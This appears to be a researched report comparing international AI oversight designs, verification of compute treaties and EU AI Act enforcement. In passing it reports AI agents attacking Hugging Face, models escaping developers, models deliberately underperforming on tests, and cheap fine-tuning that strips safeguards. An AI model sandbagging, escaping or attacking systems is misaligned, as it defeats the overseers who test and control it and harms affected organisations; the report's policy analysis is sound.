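International inspectors could detect when a national regulator was too close to its own country's companies, which certification might miss. But inspectors would also learn valuable secrets, and a government might worry that one from a rival country would take home the details of its best model. This is a much bigger problem for software than for uranium.

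Gomes also proposes a body with a role similar to the IAEA's, but focused on the chips that run AI models. He argues that simply restricting open-weight models would push people towards smuggled chips and foreign providers that nobody monitors. It would also deprive countries without the computing power to train their own models of a way to develop their own AI. He would let people download models, but would build safeguards into the chips to record or limit what the chips run.

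In one experiment he cites, researchers removed a model's safeguards by training it on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. The method worked both on a downloadable model and on one available only through its developer. An inspector could test and approve a model with its safeguards on, and a user could remove them the next day. Inspectors would therefore have to test what a model can do without its safeguards before it is released. Controls on chips wouldn't help much with changes this cheap, because people can run smaller models on ordinary computers.

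### What OpenAI has proposed

OpenAI proposed an international inspectorate in May 2023, before it had any legal duty to accept one. *Governance of Superintelligence*, published on the company's website by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said that the most advanced AI projects would probably eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The proposed authority could inspect systems, require audits, test models against safety standards and restrict how companies deployed them. These powers go further than the IAEA's, since control over deployment amounts to the power to authorise it.

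OpenAI's proposals in 2026 were weaker. In May it backed a US-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relied on a Bloomberg report. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. These tasks fall under informing and setting standards. The Tribune's account mentions no right to enter a company or stop a release.

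In the *Financial Times* on 2 July, Altman called for a "simple framework", which Chesterman and Hall describe as a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. They think this would be better than every country improvising alone, but object that Altman didn't mention the UN.

There are good reasons to include China from the start. Otherwise, Chinese developers would be outside the body's rules, so the body couldn't answer the competition argument. But American leadership would put OpenAI's home government in charge of the body that oversees OpenAI, and China may not want to join on those terms.

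OpenAI may have asked for a forum rather than inspectors in 2026 because it thought the US and China would never accept inspectors, or because it no longer wanted them itself. Nine days after Altman's article, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face. A forum could have discussed the attack but would have had no right to enter OpenAI and read the logs.

### A joint international laboratory

A joint laboratory could do safety research, build frontier models or both, but Ho and colleagues propose a separate body for each task. Their AI Safety Project would study how to make models safe, while their Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced models and share them with its members. Governments and development programmes would pool the money, and companies could supply the technology.

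Countries could earn membership by accepting oversight, for example by agreeing to stricter regulation in return for access to the Collaborative's models. The Collaborative could also use those models to find and fix weaknesses in power grids and hospitals before anyone attacked them. But a model that is good at finding such weaknesses is also useful to attackers, and each member that receives it adds to the risk that one of them will misuse or lose it.

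An international AI laboratory would not supervise other developers' work. It would be another developer itself unless it had a monopoly, like the one the Baruch Plan proposed for research on atomic explosives.

In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, which has five teams with full enmity, a new joint laboratory would be a sixth team and would raise the risk of disaster from 60 to 67 percent. If four of the five teams merged into the laboratory, only two teams would remain and the risk would fall to zero. This assumes that the merged team is no more capable than the other one, which is unlikely. Still, a joint laboratory would do much more to slow a race if existing developers joined it.

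### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal would stop frontier development altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of 15 articles. The researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They want nobody to build it until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades.

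#### Who would be in charge

Article III calls the treaty's members the coalition and puts an Executive Council in charge. The Council would start with the United States and China and could add other members later. Both countries would have to agree to any new policy or budget, and the Council's members would pay the regular costs.

A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and set detailed rules. Its director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Either Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

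Scher and colleagues chose this structure because the United States and China lead AI development and a small Council can act quickly. They also think neither country can solve the problem alone. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, they expect another country would catch up in a couple of years.

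Countries other than the United States and China would have very little say. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect when the Executive Council agrees to it. France, for example, could join the treaty, and the United States and China could later change it over French objections. This arrangement does little to address the argument that everyone at risk from AI should have a vote.

#### Limits on training

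Article IV sets the rules according to how much compute a developer uses to train a model.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports the plan, code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer can use only methods on an approved list. |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology |

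The upper limit is a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. It is also lower than the compute used for some models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but the draft would ban training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

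Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. They set the limit low because they think one that is too high could be catastrophic. The drawback is that many harmless models would need permission or an exception.

Article V would address hidden chips by requiring every state to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. At half speed, which is more realistic, a developer with 16 hidden chips would need four years to reach that limit.

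This protection would weaken quickly if researchers kept finding better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take one twenty-seventh as much. The 16 hidden chips could then train it in 27 days at full speed.

Article VIII of the proposal by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers in total, few enough to keep track of. They admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

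#### Inspections and the use of force

If a state suspects another of cheating, Article XI gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Under Article X, the Council can also order a challenge inspection. The accused state then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, compared with the 108 hours the Chemical Weapons Convention allows after inspectors arrive in the country.

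Under the proposed treaty, both the United States and China would have to approve every challenge inspection, whereas no single country can veto one under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Either of the two countries with the most advanced AI could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. It could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty.

Scher and colleagues rely partly on American and Chinese intelligence services to fill this gap. If intelligence turns up credible evidence of a forbidden project, Article XII lets any member act against it. The member would normally have to try measures such as sanctions first, but as a last resort it could sabotage or bomb the project's data centre. The Council would review the action afterwards, and other members would promise not to retaliate if the attack met the treaty's conditions.

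According to the proposal, an explicit threat would deter cheating, and the treaty could set limits on attacks. It bans using them to seize territory, for example. But if China suspected an American data centre of cheating and the United States blocked the inspection, China would have to decide whether to use sanctions or force based on its own intelligence, which could be wrong. Barring the inspected country from voting would make the treaty safer, but it would probably also make the United States and China less willing to sign it.

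#### The case for the treaty and the objections

The argument for the treaty rests mainly on the risk of extinction. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and argue that no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear power station. They also think that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably do what people want. If they are right, the risk would justify decades of slower progress. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would see the same delay as an enormous loss of useful technology.

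Critics of AI controls, including Narayanan and Kapoor, would prefer to strengthen society's defences. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, such as biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers could do a lot of damage first. This is a good argument for some controls, but it doesn't show that they have to include a ban on research.

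Another objection is that the treaty would help authoritarian governments, since it requires them to centralise chips and monitor researchers. The proposal accepts this danger but argues that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of it. This comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Otherwise, the treaty would create new surveillance powers to prevent something that might not have happened anyway.

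Scher and colleagues agree that governments aren't ready to sign the full treaty. They describe a possible route that starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports every year and warn each other about large training runs. Negotiations on binding limits would come later. The early steps would be useful even to governments that never wanted the full treaty.

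### One dangerous model under each design

Suppose a company in country A has trained a model that can break into well-defended networks without human help, and wants to release it. Everyone agrees that the model crosses the threshold for a dangerous cyber capability. Country A belongs to whichever oversight body is in place.

Some proposals don't specify exactly what would happen next. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) listed an AI institution's main powers and its response to violations among the topics that still needed work. Where a proposal leaves a gap, the table gives the most likely answer based on the powers the proposal describes.

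| Design | Who is told? | Who tests the model? | Who can stop it? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Nobody, unless the company or A's government publishes the result | The company or A's government | A's government | No deadline, and the panel's next report may be years away |
| Chesterman and Hall's agency | Member governments, through shared risk information | A's government institute, using common tests | A's government | Whenever A decides to act |
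| US-led body (OpenAI, 2026) | Member governments, through shared risk information | The company or A's government, using common benchmarks | A's government | Whenever A decides to act |
| Jurisdictional certification | A's regulator | A's regulator | A's regulator | As fast as A's law allows, with trade bans only if A loses its certificate |
| Inspectorate like the IAEA | The inspectorate, through A's declaration | International inspectors | A's government, or the inspectorate if it can restrict deployment | Depends on when inspectors arrive and how soon the board meets |
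| Joint laboratory | The laboratory, if the company chooses to share the model | The laboratory's researchers, with the company's consent | A's government | No deadline |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | The Technical Body, before training starts | The Technical Body | American or Chinese inspectors before training, and the Technical Body during it | Before the model is finished |

Under most of these designs, only A's government can stop the company quickly. The international body can find out about the problem, embarrass A or penalize it for not acting, but the company could release the model, or even publish its weights, in the meantime.

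The draft treaty avoids the delay by requiring permission before training. If the company got through that stage, the treaty would help less. Article IV's order to pause applies to training, and Scher and colleagues admit that controlling the use of a dangerous finished model would require more invasive measures. If the company had trained the model in secret, inspectors could get in within 24 hours of a Council decision, but the draft sets no deadline for the Council to decide.

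The effect of losing a certificate also depends on the country. Thailand's AI companies could be cut off from most of their foreign customers, but many countries might prefer to keep trading with the United States even if it lost its certificate. Under the draft treaty, the United States could therefore refuse an inspection that Thailand would have to accept.

States could close some of these gaps by combining parts of several designs. The certification standards could require every member country to ban the release of a frontier model until someone outside the company had tested it. International inspectors could then take part in the tests alongside the national regulator. Only the country could order the company to stop, but the company would have to wait for the results, and a regulator that ignored them would put the country's certificate at risk.

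## Whether compliance with an international agreement can be checked

The United States and China have little reason to limit their AI development if neither can tell whether the other is cheating. An agreement between them would need verification, which is the collection of evidence that a party is complying.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists the available methods and estimates how long each would take to develop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into six groups, and the team checked its analysis in 18 interviews with experts. The 2025 study is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and hasn't had formal peer review. Both teams think that states could eventually check each other's AI development, but that most of the technical tools aren't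 ready.

### Why inspectors would count chips

Training a frontier model takes algorithms, data, electricity and chips. Algorithms and data fit on a drive that an inspector could easily miss. Large amounts of electricity are harder to hide, but factories and hospitals use electricity too. Baker and colleagues therefore build their scheme around chips, which take up space and have fewer other uses.

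AI chip production has bottlenecks beyond Nvidia and TSMC. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that produce cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors at those factories could record each new chip and follow it to a data centre.

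Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and most contain no AI chips. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so finding one building may reveal only part of a project.

### What a large training run looks like

Suppose a treaty requires permission for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer has chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. A run of that size would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. The developer could complete it in 100 days with about 29,000 chips, which would cost about $870 million at $30,000 each.

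Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW). At that rate, 29,000 chips would draw 29 MW and use about 70 gigawatt-hours over the 100 days.

Satellite images can show the equipment that cools the chips, though not the chips themselves. A site with 10,000 chips fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. Ordinary buildings of that size rarely have cooling towers. The local electricity company would also notice a heavy load that barely changed between day and night, though a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill can have a similar load.

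An inspector inside a data center could count the chips, read their serial numbers and check the power meter, but none of this would show whether the chips were training a forbidden model or running a chatbot.

A banned training run is much harder to detect if the treaty sets the maximum allowed compute lower. Koopmanschap and Barten compared proposals that would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP, in the draft treaty on superintelligence, to 10²⁷ FLOP.

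| Training limit (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 MW | Cooling like that of many ordinary commercial buildings |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW | Cooling towers that look out of place on a small building |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 MW | A huge data centre, or several large ones |

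Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their estimate of what satellites can detect relies on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

### Accounting for every chip

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job into four claims to check:

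- the developer really did the work it declared;
- that work followed the rules;
- known data centres did no other large jobs;
- nobody has a large data centre that the inspectors don't know about.

A cheat has to evade only one of these checks. If three of them catch cheating 90 percent of the time and the fourth catches it only 20 percent, a well-informed cheat will choose the fourth. The overall chance of detection is then about 20 percent, and deterring developers like A and B in the earlier example depends on that figure.

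Both teams suggest compute accounting to check that known data centres did no other large jobs. The operator adds up everything its chips did and shows that too little time is left for a forbidden job. For example, a site with 29,000 chips has about 2.9 million chip-days available in 100 days. If the operator can prove that it spent 2.8 million of them serving customers and running approved experiments, the other 100,000 are enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is far below 10²⁶, but more than three times the draft treaty's limit. A lower limit therefore requires much more accurate accounts.

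Computation is difficult to account for accurately because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A dishonest operator could say that all the extra work was repetition when some of it was a secret job.

### The methods and what they reveal to a rival

Every method gives the inspector some information that a rival government might want. The development times in this table are Scher and Thiergart's rough estimates from November 2024, not test results.

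| Method | What it can detect or prevent | Development time | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips with no declared owner or location | Under 1 year | Where the data centres are |
| Data centre inspection | Missing, extra or altered chips | Under 1 year | The size and layout of the site |
| Location check built into chips | Chips that have left their declared area | 2 to 4 years | The rough location of each chip |
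| Secure processor beside each chip | Forbidden work, which it could also block | 2 to 5 years | Code and model weights, if the security fails |
| Speed limits on networks | Large training runs across many groups of chips | Under 1 year | Very little |
| Power measurement | Work that doesn't match an approved pattern | Under 2 years | When the chips are busy, plus some code during setup |
| Re-running declared work | False claims about how a developer trained a model | 1 to 5 years | The model, code and data, if the secure site leaks |
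| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Under 1 year | Anything else that staff reveal |
| National intelligence | Any breach that an agency can uncover | Already in use | Anything else the agency finds |

The quickest methods mostly require access rather than new technology. Inspectors could already read a developer's code if its government let them, but they would see some of the country's most valuable secrets. They could also cut off a data centre's power to make sure it had stopped work. This would reveal no secrets, but it would stop all the centre's harmless work too. Most of the research aims to give inspectors enough evidence without exposing secrets or stopping harmless work.

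#### Checks built into chips

Servers in known places could help verify a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a thousandth of a second. If a reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip can't be more than about 300 km from the server, because the signal had to travel there and back.

The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracts the key can put it in another computer, which can then answer in the chip's place while the chip is somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a well-funded government.

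The record of similar security features is poor. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification. A flaw in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

One alternative is to put a separate, simpler processor next to each AI chip, inside a box that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could record what the chip does or refuse to let it run forbidden work. Engineers could add it to existing chips and design it for security instead of speed. But each government would have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden a fault in the design.

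Several governments could also share control of the chips, so that a large training run could start only after each had approved it with its own digital key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes a global "pause button" for AI training, relies on similar hardware controls. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that nobody has built a prototype of the shared-key system. Its designers would have to decide, for example, what happens when a government doesn't respond.

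#### Limits on the network

Scher and Thiergart think slowing the connections between groups of chips may be one of the best options if states need verification soon. It would work with existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

The method relies on a difference in how chips communicate when training a model and when running it. During training, groups of chips work on different data and repeatedly exchange corrections to the model's weights. Once the model is finished, each group can process customers' requests separately and send out only text.

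If inspectors divided a data centre into groups of 128 chips and limited each group to a connection of one gigabit per second, sending the corrections for a trillion-weight model once would take about four and a half hours. The corrections come to about two terabytes, as much as the weights themselves. A training run with 10,000 such exchanges would spend about five years on them. The same connection could carry more than 600,000 short pieces of text a second, at 200 bytes each.

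A developer could get around the limit by compressing the corrections or exchanging them less often, and researchers are already working on training methods that need less communication. The limit would also hinder some permitted work, such as generating video.

#### People who might talk

Secret projects need staff, and some of them may object. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 percent. With only 20 carefully chosen people, that chance would fall to 18 percent.

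Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, so that a government can't simply block reports. Rewards and anonymity might encourage people to speak up. Scher and Thiergart also suggest offering asylum and holding interviews on neutral ground. An agreed list of questions would help keep the conversation away from trade secrets.

These methods need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work in a country that watches its researchers closely. They may also become less useful as AI takes over more of the work and secret projects need fewer people.

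National intelligence agencies can investigate a country without its permission. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them, and the United States and China would certainly watch each other. A smaller country would probably have to rely on what one of those two said it had found.

### How to prove a claim without handing over the model

A government may want to show that a domestic developer trained a model on approved data, or used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, without giving the model to a rival. In principle it can do this with a hash, a short digital fingerprint of a file. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash, but nobody can work out the file from the hash alone.

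Both teams describe ways to check a training run by repeating small parts of it. Combined with hashes, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records the data and settings it used. It sends the inspector hashes of these files as it goes, so it can't rewrite the record later.
2. After training, the inspector picks some short segments of the run at random.
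3. The developer takes the files for those segments to a secure data centre that both sides trust.
4. Computers there check the files against the hashes and repeat each segment. The result should match the next set of weights that the developer saved.
5. The inspector learns whether the segments passed, and perhaps how much compute they used. The weights, data and code never leave the building except with the developer.

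Suppose the developer divides a run into 10,000 segments and fakes 100 of them. If the inspector checks 300, the chance of finding at least one fake is about 95 percent. The checks would take 3 percent of the original compute, or roughly 870 chips for 100 days if the run used 10²⁶ FLOP.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply and guard the computers in the secure data centre, while the developer's side controls what leaves it. The data centre might need a metal shield to block radio signals and guards to stop people from carrying out drives. The procedure wouldn't reveal the model if everything worked, but a single leak could expose the whole model.

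Repeating a calculation on AI chips doesn't always give the same answer, because the order in which the chips add numbers can affect the rounding. If inspectors allow small differences when they repeat a developer's calculations, the developer might be able to hide information in those differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) is one attempt to make repeated answers match exactly when a model is in use. Developers might also be able to create a false training record that passes the checks, and researchers don't yet have a complete defence against this.

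Even a perfect training record shows only that the developer trained the model it declared. To show that the developer didn't also train an undeclared model, inspectors need to account for the rest of its chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would help inspectors check compliance by sitting on every cable into or out of a chip cluster and sending them hashes of the traffic. A passive optical splitter would give the developer a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The inspector could later choose hashes at random and require the developer to produce the matching data in a secure facility.

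If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out by cable, but it couldn't stop the work itself. Guards would still have to look for hidden transmitters.

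### What researchers have tested

The UK AI Security Institute has piloted one part of this system with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. Baker and colleagues report that the pilot used security features in existing chips to run confidential safety tests. Such features let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. The pilot shows that cooperative organisations can do this, but not that the chips would protect secrets from a hostile government. Baker and colleagues expect that current versions are hackable.

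Better chip security wouldn't fix a weak test either. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers or the models themselves could deliberately perform badly.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research institute Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It did this from public information, without any right to inspect. Finding out where they are is harder, and Epoch's separate catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 percent of the chips.

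Several groups are trying to work out what chips are doing from the power they use. Scher and Thiergart report that earlier attempts to recognise different kinds of work this way were effective. But they think a government could disguise training by running it perhaps 20 percent less efficiently, a loss it could easily tolerate. They suggest that inspectors first read the code while recording the chips' normal power use, then return only if the pattern changes.

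*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current in an Nvidia H200 during training, ordinary use of a model and work unrelated to AI. The researchers also hid periods of training inside work declared as serving customers, as someone trying to deceive an inspector might. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) belongs to the same line of research. Measurements on an H200 are a useful start, but an inspector would have to do this for thousands of chips in someone else's building.

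Nobody has yet tested a complete verification system against a government that was trying to evade it. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every method of cheating they could think of, but they expect states could get around the checks on chips, networks and power until engineers have built and attacked real versions. They call for pilot projects and for experts to try to break the designs. Companies could start both before there is a treaty.

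### Hidden chips and scattered training

Inspectors would start with many chips that nobody had tracked. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI couldn't link to a particular company, it attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for about 34 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

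A government that wanted to hide its chips could put them underground or disguise the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner is actively concealing them. The example run uses 29,000 chips, which is within that range. But if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden supply couldn't grow, and they could concentrate on finding chips made before tracking began.

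The developer could also divide the work among 29 sites with 1,000 chips each. Every site would draw about 1 MW and use the sort of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres of at least that size, too many for inspectors to visit without a tip about where to look. With 100 chips per site, the developer would need 290 sites, each of which would fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

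Training a model across scattered sites is slower and harder to coordinate, and there are more places where someone might notice it. Whistleblowers and records of chip sales would be more useful than satellites for detecting it. But Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may eventually have to monitor data centres with only a few hundred chips, which would make verification more expensive and much more intrusive.

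### Better algorithms

Better algorithms would quickly reduce the chips and power needed for the example run. The draft treaty assumes that the compute needed falls to a third of its previous level every year. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 9,600 in a year and 3,200 in two. Its power draw would fall from 29 MW to just under 10 MW after one year, roughly the point at which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

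Improvements in the chips would speed this up. Gomes cites Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which found that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improved by 40 percent a year. If that also continued, the same model would need only about 1.6 MW after two years. The real rates could be higher or lower, but the site would become hard to find within a few years even if progress were considerably slower.

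Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad tests of ability to decide when to lower the limit. If a new model needed only half the compute to match an older one, for example, regulators could halve the limit. This would keep the rule up to date, but each reduction would bring smaller data centres under inspection, including more that do harmless work.

Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to supervise the newest models while governments prepare for others to catch up. They don't think inspectors can permanently stop any particular ability from spreading. Supervising the newest models is more realistic because developers at the frontier use far more chips than those who copy them later. By early 2025, the largest projects were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips, and an inspectorate could probably keep track of projects that large.

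### Published weights and the use of finished models

Counting chips in large data centres does little to control a model once its weights are public. Gomes points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on their own computers, where no cloud company can monitor them. Removing a model's safeguards also takes so little training that no practical limit on training compute would catch it.

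An agreement could require tests before an AI model is published, and inspectors could check that the developer had published the tested version. But inspectors couldn't recall the model if someone later discovered that it had a dangerous ability.

Models with secret weights are easier to control, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A trillion-weight model needs about 2,000 gigabytes of memory, or 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A government could train a model openly, pass every inspection and then run a copy for cyberattacks at a secret site. Baker and colleagues designed their system for work that uses thousands of chips for months, and they acknowledge that it may miss dangerous uses on a smaller scale.

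To supervise the use of a model, inspectors would have to know where every copy was and check that each had the required safeguards. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few closely monitored data centres. Customers could still use the model over the internet. The data centres would have to be secured against the developer's own staff and government as well as outside thieves, since the staff or the government could also have a reason to make an extra copy.

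## Laws and public institutes that already supervise developers across borders

The European Union's 27 member states have already delegated supervision of AI developers to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from OpenAI or Anthropic, test their models and order those models off the European market. There is also a treaty on AI and human rights, and a network of public institutes that test models together, but both have much weaker powers.

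### Which models the European rules cover

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn a written request into images or video. A model that only forecasts the weather doesn't count, however much compute its training took.

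Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents, and loss of control.

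The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model isn't dangerous enough for the stricter class. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if it considers the model dangerous.

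Providers of these models must also:

- test them, including by red-teaming;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself when it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Removing a model's safeguards with ten training examples, as in the experiment Gomes cites, takes a tiny fraction of that amount, so someone who did this would not normally take on a provider's duties.

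The rules apply to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Providers outside the EU have to appoint a representative there. OpenAI could avoid most of these rules by selling nothing in the EU, so the Commission's authority over it depends largely on how much OpenAI wants customers there.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act states the duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Microsoft also signed it, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

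Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they do.

The Code also fills gaps in the law. The Act only requires providers of very capable models to test them, while the Code asks for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The duty to use outside evaluators is therefore firmer for a signatory than for Meta. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, overstated the Act when she told Portuguese journalists in November that it obliges these providers to use outside experts for testing.

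Under the Code, a developer generally has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to work out that its agents were probably responsible, and such a deadline would not have sped up that discovery.

### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic up to July 2026 therefore happened when the duties applied but before anyone could punish a company for breaching them.

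| Power | What the Commission can do | Used against OpenAI or Anthropic by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Require documents and answers | Yes |
| Evaluate (Article 92) | Test a model itself or through experts it appoints, with access to source code if needed | No |
| Require measures (Article 93) | Tell a provider to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No |
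| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

The Commission normally starts at the top of this table. It can move to an evaluation if it needs to investigate a systemic risk or, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains, if a company's answers are inadequate. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access for an evaluation. It therefore has a legal right of access that the evaluators invited by OpenAI and Anthropic don't have.

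The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. In one set, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a proper summary of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the Office.

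On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office thought they were insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It asked about every case in which a model had escaped, whether anyone in the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. The Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts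 helped write the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

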